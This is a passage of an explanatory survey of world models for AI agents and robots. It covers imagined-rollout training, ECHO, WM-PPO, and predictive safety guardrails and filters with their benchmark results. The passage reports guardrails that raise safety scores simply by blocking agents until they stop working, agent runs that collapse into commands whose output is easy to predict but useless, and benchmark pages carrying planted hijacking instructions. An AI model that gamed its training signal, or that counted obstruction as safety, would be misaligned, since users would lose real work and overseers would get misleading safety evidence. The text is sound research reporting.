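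The developer should then run whole tasks at this horizon and at a few shorter and longer ones, because the RoboJEPA tests showed that lower prediction error does not always lead to better plans. The horizon must also be long enough to include the consequence that distinguishes one action from another. If the benefit of washing appears after three steps and the forecast is reliable for only two, the robot needs a better model, a value estimate or a coarser step.

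## Training foresight into the agent itself

Every planner described so far runs its world model while the agent is working, which slows down each decision. Developers can instead use the predictions during training, so that the policy can later act without running a separate world model. A robot that has learned to take stained plates to the sink doesn't need a rollout each time it sees one. The policy can learn this foresight by practising on imagined rollouts, by learning to predict observations itself, or by learning from scores given to predicted consequences.

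### Practising on imagined rollouts

Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts from its world model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) groups it with MuZero as an explicit world model, meaning that the agent has direct access to a learned rule for how its surroundings change. MuZero uses the rule to search for each move, while Dreamer uses it for practice. Its training repeats five steps:

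1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what it observes.
2. The world model trains on the recorded experience.
3. Starting from recorded states, the policy and the model produce many short rollouts. The policy chooses each action, and the model predicts the result and the reward.
4. The critic learns to estimate the total reward, including what would follow the last predicted step.
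5. The policy changes so that actions with better predicted results than the critic expected become more likely.

After training, each decision takes a single pass through the policy instead of a search that may need thousands of model steps.

The policy can also learn the model's errors through practice. If the model predicts that a plate can pass through a closed cupboard door, the policy learns to push plates at closed doors. A planner stops doing this once developers correct the model, but a trained policy continues until it is retrained. Step 1 limits the damage because the agent tries this in reality and records the plate hitting the door. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft, can't correct its errors this way during training.

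### Predicting observations as well as acting

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks in a command-line terminal. The network that writes the commands also learns to predict what the terminal will print, so there is no separate world model.

ECHO adds this prediction task to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The agent attempts each task 16 times and receives a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they fail. GRPO then gives attempt $i$ the score

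$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Every token the agent wrote in that attempt gets the same score. If one attempt succeeds, it scores about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, this happens to 44% of groups.

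Failed attempts still contain a lot of information about the terminal. Suppose the agent runs a script and the terminal reports a missing package. GRPO uses the message only as context for the next command, whereas ECHO also trains the network to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The first term applies to the tokens that the agent wrote. In the second, $O$ contains all the tokens that came back from the environment, and $O'$ contains only those that the terminal itself printed. $O'$ leaves out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. GRPO already computes the network's output at every position, so the second term needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation.

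A network that can predict the results of commands may also choose better commands, because both tasks use the same parameters. Predicting terminal output over many steps also requires the network to retain some information that earlier output didn't show. For example, if the agent deletes a folder, the network must retain that fact to predict that the folder will be missing from a later listing.

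The weight $\lambda$ has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues found that values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well and used 0.05. At 0.1, performance levelled off or fell, and at 0.2, some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

They trained three models on 8,770 tasks. One of these, OpenThinker, was a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The success rates were:

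| Model | Test | Before | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 held-out tasks | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| OpenThinker | 100 held-out tasks | 38.5% | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| OpenThinker | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 held-out tasks | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

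ECHO roughly doubled the scores of the two Qwen3 models on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test. But each model made only 445 attempts, and Qwen3-8B's successes rose from 12 to 23. OpenThinker gained one success. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO and no demonstrations matched OpenThinker trained with GRPO.

The models also became better at prediction. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the loss on terminal output from 2,168 attempts by a different, stronger model. On the held-out tasks, the loss of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.24 to 0.07 per token, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from 79% to 93%. GRPO alone greatly improved task success but barely changed this loss, which shows that an agent can become much better at its tasks without becoming better at predicting what it will observe.

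Training an agent to predict what it will observe can sometimes improve its policy without any reward. The team took their best 8-billion-parameter model, switched off the GRPO term, and trained it for 100 more steps on terminal output alone. At best, success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks and by 10 points on a set of Python tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. For the Python tasks and the third set, the team kept only attempts in which every command was correctly formatted, because the model might otherwise have learned mostly to predict its own formatting errors.

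Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* describes a follow-up study that shows when this kind of training can go wrong. An agent learning Forth, an uncommon programming language, did better when it predicted the results of running code but not the text of the documentation. Its performance on Forth test tasks collapsed after about 500 steps, probably from overfitting. With web search, overfitting began after one pass through the data, because it is easier for a model to memorise web pages than to learn to predict them.

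An agent can also learn to predict before it learns to act. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposes several other actions, carries them out, and records what happens. The agent first learns to predict these results and then to imitate the expert. This training beat imitation alone in all eight environments tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 47.3% to 58.6% in WebShop and from 80.5% to 85.9% in ALFWorld. Reinforcement learning also ended at a higher level when it started from these models.

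Seeing the results of the alternatives seems to help the agent more than just knowing that the expert chose differently. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the expert's actions over the same alternatives, without showing it the results, WebShop success reached only 53.1%. Their method requires the agent to actually try the alternatives, so developers need a copy of the environment in which a mistaken purchase spends no real money.

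### Scoring predicted consequences

An agent can correctly predict what it will observe without knowing whether that result is good for the task. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while a short message that a mug is hot may mean that the task is nearly finished. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* introduced WM-PPO in November 2026, which uses a critic to judge whether the predicted result is good for the task. WM-PPO extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together.

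In the two test environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is therefore the probability that the current policy will succeed from there. Ordinary PPO applies the critic only to states the agent reaches, while WM-PPO also applies it to the states a world model predicts would follow other actions.

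The team first tested this idea without changing the policy. In 274 ALFWorld games, the policy proposed four actions at every step, and the agent chose among them in different ways:

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| Took a single proposed action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
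| Critic's value of the true next state | 70.4% |

On held-out data, the trained model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen. It exactly predicted only 26% of those that revealed new objects, because the history doesn't show what is inside a closed cupboard. A wrong guess can still be useful if it is likely.

True next states may have worked better than predicted ones mainly because they come with an updated list of available actions, which predicted states lack, rather than because of prediction errors. When the team combined the true observation with the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with predictions.

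The critic was often unreliable. The team tested it on 195 pairs of actions, estimating each action's success rate by playing on from it three times. The critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, and 71% in the quarter of pairs where its two values differed most. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other failed all three times, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

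Finally, the team used the comparisons to train the policy. One round of training raised its success rate without the world model from 57.1% to 65.3%, close to its rate when it consulted the world model at every step. The same training with majority-vote choices did not help (56.9%).

The full method repeats this process as the policy improves. The policy samples four actions at each step and carries out the first. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the critic values the resulting states. Each sample $k$ then receives an extra training signal,

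$$A_k = w\,(z_k - \bar z),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the sample is the action with the highest value and 0 otherwise, $\bar z$ is the average of the four $z_k$, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot holds a dirty plate, and its four samples are to wash it, to open a drawer, and twice to put it in the cupboard. If washing has the highest value and $w$ is 1, washing gets +0.75 and each of the other samples gets −0.25. The average of the four values also serves as an extra target for the critic, with the same weight $w$. Real outcomes remain the critic's main source of training.

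### The gate

A gate sets the weight $w$ according to how reliable similar comparisons have been. After each full attempt at a task, the agent replays it up to a randomly chosen step, takes a different action if the policy can propose one, and continues to the end. It does this three times per task. When the agent takes a different action, the result is a pair of actions from the same state with two real outcomes, which the team compares with the critic's preference.

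The gate sorts these pairs into three groups according to the gap between the two predicted values. The boundaries separate the smallest half of the gaps, the next 30% and the largest 20%, as measured at the steps of the current attempts. For each group, it calculates the average gain $g$ from following the preference. A pair counts as +1 if only the preferred action led to success, −1 if only the other did, and 0 if the outcomes were the same. With $n$ pairs from the previous four training rounds, the weight is

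$$w = \frac{n}{n+40} \times \frac{g}{0.05},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. A group with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight.

Suppose the group with the largest gaps has 80 pairs. The preference was right in 14, wrong in 6, and made no difference in 60, so $g$ is 0.10. The formula gives 1.33, so the group gets the full weight of 1. The group with the smallest gaps has 240 pairs. The preference was right in 20 and wrong in 18, so $g$ is about 0.008 and the weight is 0.14. If the wrong preferences had outnumbered the right ones, the weight would have been zero.

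Late in training on ScienceWorld, the preferred action had the better outcome in 84% of the pairs with large gaps and different outcomes. Preferences with smaller gaps were close to chance. In a test with one training run per setting, success rose fastest at first without the gate but later fell behind, because unreliable comparisons kept their full weight.

### Results of WM-PPO

All the methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model after a short period of PPO training, with success rates of 27.0% on ALFWorld and 20.8% on ScienceWorld. After further training, the policies acted alone and achieved:

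| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with the extra branches but no predictions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| PaW (the policy also predicts observations, as in ECHO) | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| WM-PPO with a world model that stops learning | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

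The evidence for foresight is stronger on ScienceWorld than on ALFWorld. On ALFWorld, WM-PPO beat PPO by 24 points, but the agent gained 15 of those points by playing the extra branches without any predictions. PPO's results ranged from 52% to 70% over three runs, and three refinements of PPO reached 86% to 87% without a world model. On ScienceWorld, WM-PPO beat PPO by 13.6 points, of which the branches alone added only 1.5, and the best method without a world model reached 46.5%. WM-PPO took 13% more real steps than PPO, but PPO was still 9 points behind when given even more steps than that.

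The world model also had to keep learning. As the policy improved, it reached new states, and a model that had stopped training became less accurate in those states. On ScienceWorld pairs from late in training that had different outcomes, its large-gap preferences were right 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% for the updated model in a matching run.

The trained policy was better at doing things in the right order. In ALFWorld tasks that require heating, cooling or cleaning an object, it put the object away too early in 17% of the games in which it had picked it up, compared with 41% for PPO.

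Training used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, although the finished policy needs no extra computation. The method also depends on returning to earlier states by replaying an attempt, which worked because both environments are deterministic. The world model makes only one prediction per action, so an unlikely accident may never appear in training. Every failure also gets a reward of 0, so the critic isn't trained to distinguish a broken plate from a task that ran out of time.

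### What a capable policy reveals about its surroundings

A policy may contain information about its surroundings even if it never trained on predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions, the choices of a capable agent are enough to reconstruct an approximate world model. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the state in full, and the transition probabilities never change.
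- The agent can get from any state to any other, given enough steps.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as input and has no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

If these hold, anyone who can give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can estimate every transition probability $p = p(s' \mid s, a)$ with an error of at most

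$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method uses goals that work like bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot succeeds when it picks up a plate with a light grip. We give it a choice of two goals, each with a different first action. Both require 100 attempts with a light grip, but one requires at most $k$ successes and the other requires more than $k$. The robot's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ is near 30, the probability of success is about 0.30.

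The bound tightens as the agent masters longer goals. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for a probability of 0.30 is at most 0.07. But for a probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so a capable agent may have learned nothing about a 1% risk. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

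They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the last premise. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem proves that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent computes rollouts or uses such a model to choose its actions. The premises also exclude much of what makes foresight valuable for safety. Irreversible damage violates the second premise, because a robot that breaks its only plate, for example, can't return to the state in which the plate was whole.

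*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to policies with some randomness and to agents that see only part of the state. The goals in this version still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The range of goals also matters, because a policy that is optimal for a single reward function doesn't contain full information about its environment, according to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026).

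### Speed or a forecast to check

A policy with built-in foresight can act quickly. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) notes that a separate simulator can slow an agent down and may be a poor match for the policy that uses it.

But a policy that returns only an action gives no forecast that people could check beforehand or compare with the next observation. Such a policy is also harder to correct. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that current language agents have partial world models spread across their prompts, weights, tools and program code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. If someone replaces the kitchen tap, a policy trained with the old tap needs new practice, while a planner with a separate world model can use that model as soon as developers retrain it.

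Developers can get a forecast from the agent by asking for one. The policy in *Internalizing the Future* writes out an imagined plan before it acts. A model trained with ECHO can predict a command's output before running it. After the command has run, developers can also read the probability the model assigned to the real output. This takes little extra compute because the model has to process that output anyway. With WM-PPO, developers can keep the world model after training and run it alongside the policy.

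Requesting a full forecast at every step would give up much of the speed, so full forecasts make most sense before actions that are hard to undo. The policy may not have used the forecast to choose its action, and agents often neglect forecasts even when a simulator is available. The forecast can still reveal a fault, because if a camera is frozen or a water valve is closed, the observations will not match an accurate forecast.

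## Screening actions for harm before they are carried out

Forecasts can also help a predictive guardrail determine whether an agent should take a hard-to-undo action at all. A planner compares actions to find the best one, whereas a guardrail estimates whether an action the agent has already proposed will do harm. Developers can therefore add a guardrail to an agent they didn't train.

### From a forecast to a verdict

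The check runs between the agent's proposal and its execution:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the guardrail holds it back.
2. A world model forecasts what the action will lead to.
3. The guardrail compares the forecast with written rules, such as a ban on publishing personal data, or a trained network gives the forecast a danger score.
4. The guardrail allows the action, attaches a warning, asks the agent for a revision, or blocks it.
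5. If the agent revises the action, the new version goes through the same steps.

A warning, unlike a block, leaves the decision with the agent or its user. The forecast and its comparison with the rules can fail separately. For example, a model may correctly predict that a file will become public, but the guardrail will let the action through if no rule covers that file.

Most guardrails for computer-using agents judge an action only from the current screen. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this fails. An agent has to get a project's code running, and the code needs a different version of Python. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which would give the project its own copy of Python, so the agent tries to change the version for the whole computer. On the current screen, this looks like a routine upgrade that fixes an error. But the package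 manager and other essential services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system. A forecast that covers those services can reveal the problem before the agent runs the command.

The two kinds of check overlap, because a language model that sees only the command may still flag changing the system's Python as risky. A predictive guardrail makes the model predict the command's later consequences every time.

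In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails that judge a proposed action from the user's instruction and the current screen. On 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, the best guardrail chose the right label 79.9% of the time. The researchers also built 45 harmless-sounding tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage, for example by overwriting a file. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, unsafe completions fell to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28.

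### SafePred

SafePred first converts safety documents into a list of structured rules and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. For each proposed action, a language model receives the rules, the task, the current screen, the recent steps and the agent's plan. It writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle or causes an irreversible change.

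Chen and colleagues make the long-term forecast a single written judgement instead of a step-by-step rollout, because errors in a rollout compound and the predictions drift away from the real state of the computer. But without a rollout, there are no predicted intermediate states to check against what happens.

The language model lists the rules that the predicted results would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score $r$. The agent may carry out action $a$ if

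$$r(a) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set in advance. If no proposed action passes, the guardrail explains the predicted harm, and the agent revises both its next action and its overall plan. This repeats up to a maximum number of attempts. In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt. The guardrail predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and after reading this the agent stopped and waited for a person to type one.

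Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from a benchmark called OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP, where pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max ran both SafePred and HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges only the current state:

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
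|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a guardrail. However, these results give little evidence about delayed harm. The planted instructions in WASP are already on the screen, so an agent doesn't need to look far ahead to avoid them. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and GPT-4o followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail. The score was also 41 with HarmonyGuard, and it was 44 with SafePred. The measured advantage of predicting long-term harm is therefore only three tasks, and a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

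SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the time, although HarmonyGuard was just as slow. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 forecasts by stronger models. An agent using it followed the rules in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks. But the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so this result doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

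*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JANUS, a guardrail that trains its forecaster and judge together, favouring forecasts that help the judge reach the right verdict. SeerGuard, a guardrail for phone agents, screens the user's instruction before the agent starts and then checks each action.

### Safety filters for robots

A language model can't write forecasts fast enough for a robot arm that receives 15 commands per second. The arm's failures may also become unavoidable before they are visible. For example, once a plate has tipped past the edge of a shelf, the arm can't save it, even though the plate is still intact.

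Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that detects such states. It works in the latent space of a world model, meaning the compressed internal states $z$ that the model computes from camera images. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give failures a negative number and everything else a positive one. A second network learns the safety value

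$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The minimum makes the value negative if the robot has already failed. The maximum makes it negative if every available action leads to failure, now or later.

Suppose $\ell$ is $+1$ for an intact plate and $-1$ for a broken one. If a plate near the edge of a shelf will stay on when the robot pushes it back but fall and break when the robot pulls it, then $V = \min\{1, \max(1, -1)\} = 1$. If the plate is already tipping and will break whatever the robot does, then $V = \min\{1, \max(-1, -1)\} = -1$, even though the plate is still intact.

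While the robot works, the filter predicts the state $z'$ one step ahead for each proposed action. If $V(z')$ is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. One step is enough because $V$ summarises what can happen afterwards. The network learns $V$ from rollouts inside the world model.

In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but $V$ had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and all other runs were completed safely.

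Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of the robot spilling the sweets. A policy trained with bad habits spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled only one sweet. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

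The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it did not prevent spills from some M&Ms bags, which are stiffer. The image encoder probably represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model had not learned how a stiff bag moves.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make an unfamiliar danger look safe. They simulated a car that had to avoid a forbidden area, using a world model trained without data from inside that area. When an imagined drive entered the area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions will classify the drive as safe.

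Their version, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble predicts the next internal state, and its disagreement, after allowing for inherent randomness, gives a model uncertainty $u$. The filter then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the robot has failed or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, using normal runs that they had kept out of training. Because the penalty is part of the value, the robot avoids states that lead towards unfamiliar territory as well as the territory itself.

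In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the results were:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and model uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe made failures less common but overrode far more actions. The statistical guarantee limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but not how often it misses dangerous ones. Seo and colleagues note that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

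### Testing whether forecasts make language agents safer

A robot filter can override the arm directly, but a guardrail for a language agent usually returns text that the agent has to use well. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three increasing levels of involvement. At the first, the agent had no forecasts. At the second, it could request a forecast and then keep or change its action. At the third, a guardrail checked every eligible action, blocked those it rated too risky and prompted the agent to revise them. The forecasts followed SafePred's format.

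Four models acted as agents, one each from the Qwen, Gemini, GLM and GPT families. In the main tests, each model also wrote its own forecasts. The agents worked in HarnessAudit, which contains digital workflows such as filing a compliance report, and in IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks.

On the digital workflows, the safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, resources and the flow of information. The completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. Both run from 0 to 100:

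| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

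Compulsory checks made all four models safer on this measure, with the largest gains for GLM and Qwen, but GLM's completion score fell by more than 8 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's by almost 5. Optional forecasts lowered safety for two models and raised it for the other two. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 76.81 in the table, but 78.79 and 77.40 in the two comparisons where Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen tests to try other models as forecasters.

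The household tasks gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark's checks confirmed that it had done so safely:

| Model | None | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

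Only Gemini clearly benefited from compulsory checks, and GLM did considerably worse with them. These models completed most household tasks, whether safely or not. GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of them without forecasts, so completion alone is weak evidence of safety here.

Compulsory checks also increased average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital workflow, a 6.3-fold increase, and roughly tripled it on household tasks. Each check involves processing the rules and the history again, and each blocked action leads to a revision and another check.

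Agents that could choose whether to request a forecast did so in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows but in no more than 16% of the household tasks. Qian and colleagues had found a similar neglect of simulators. On the digital workflows, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

Using one model as both agent and forecaster may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator provides useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it judges. But the trade-off between safety and completion remained when other models did the forecasting. Compulsory checks of Qwen's actions by Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised safety by about 3 or 4 points and lowered completion by 1 or 2.

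### Missed risks and corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether a particular action in the recording would break a rule. That action was up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks, counting the current action as the first. In some tests the models predicted a later action's risk directly, and in others they first predicted the steps in between.

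Recall, the share of real risks that a model predicts, often fell after the first action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly high. But Qwen-AgentWorld's direct predictions kept comparatively steady recall on the digital workflows, and recall recovered at the last step in some of the household results. Giving models the full rules for a task could improve recall, but neither way of predicting was consistently better.

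Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts in the compulsory setting to test whether agents used their content. Four corruptions kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky but deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or empty filler. The fifth also reversed the judgement. In a separate test, the guardrail ran each action in a copy of the environment and reported what actually happened.

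| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Real result from a copy | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Qwen's safety score was higher with an irrelevant explanation than with a real one, and highest when the guardrail's risk judgements were reversed. With reversed judgements, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.70 for completion. This is probably because an agent that is repeatedly blocked takes fewer actions and so has fewer chances to break a rule.

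A guardrail can therefore appear to work simply by obstructing the agent, even if the agent learns nothing from the forecast. A higher safety score is evidence of useful foresight only if the agent still completes its tasks. These results don't prove that the forecasts were worthless, because four of the corruptions kept the original verdict. Zhao and colleagues did not include a guardrail that blocked actions at random, as often as the real one does, which would help to separate the value of the verdict from the effect of interruption.

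GLM, like Qwen, scored higher on safety but lower on completion when the explanation was missing, damaged or irrelevant. The same changes lowered both of Gemini's scores, so Gemini may have been using the explanations. Real results from a copy of the environment raised Gemini's safety score from 72.20 to 82.38 and its completion score from 88.16 to 89.70. Qwen and GLM did no better on safety with real results than with forecasts.

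In one household run, a guardrail correctly blocked a dangerous action but later allowed it. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the action through. The strip was still live, and the run failed its safety check.

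### Why most warnings can be wrong

Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes both accuracy and warnings hard to interpret. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. A guardrail catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings (1.8%) are right. The guardrail classifies about 95% of all actions correctly, while one that never gave a warning would classify 99.9% correctly.

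If false alarms were independent, a guardrail that wrongly flags 5% of safe actions would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-action tasks at least once. A 5% false alarm rate is realistic. When Chen and colleagues had SafePred label individual actions in WASP runs, it flagged 4.5% of the safe ones.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because a high proportion of their actions are harmful. In OSGuard, 128 of the 324 actions are unsafe. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the guardrail in the example would be right in 92% of its warnings there.

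In the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the warnings to be right. A more practical option is to check only actions that are hard to undo. If 1 in 20 of those is harmful, about half of the warnings are right with the same guardrail.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response loses little. Suppose there are about 55 false warnings for every real one, a harmful action loses 1,000 points, and a second check takes 1 point. Carrying out a flagged action then loses about 18 points on average, so the second check is worthwhile, but cancelling the action is not if that loses 50 points. People are a poor choice for the second check because, with so many false warnings, they would probably start approving flagged actions without looking.

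### Putting a bound on the probability of harm

A threshold on estimated harm is only as reliable as the estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* whether a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown. Their guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than averaging over theories.

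It begins with a prior probability for each theory and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories above it. For an action $x$, the bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau),$$

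where $\tau^*$ is the true theory. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of $\tau^*$, the bound holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guardrail blocks the action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose a robot is about to carry a stack of plates, and its guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of breaking one. Given the data, the gripper has a 70% chance of being sound, a 25% chance of being slightly worn and a 5% chance of being badly worn. The chances of a breakage under these theories are 1%, 4% and 30%. The weighted average is 3.2%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plausible set leaves out the badly worn gripper, so the bound is 4% and the guardrail allows the action. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the set includes the badly worn gripper, so the bound rises to 30% and the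 guardrail blocks the action.

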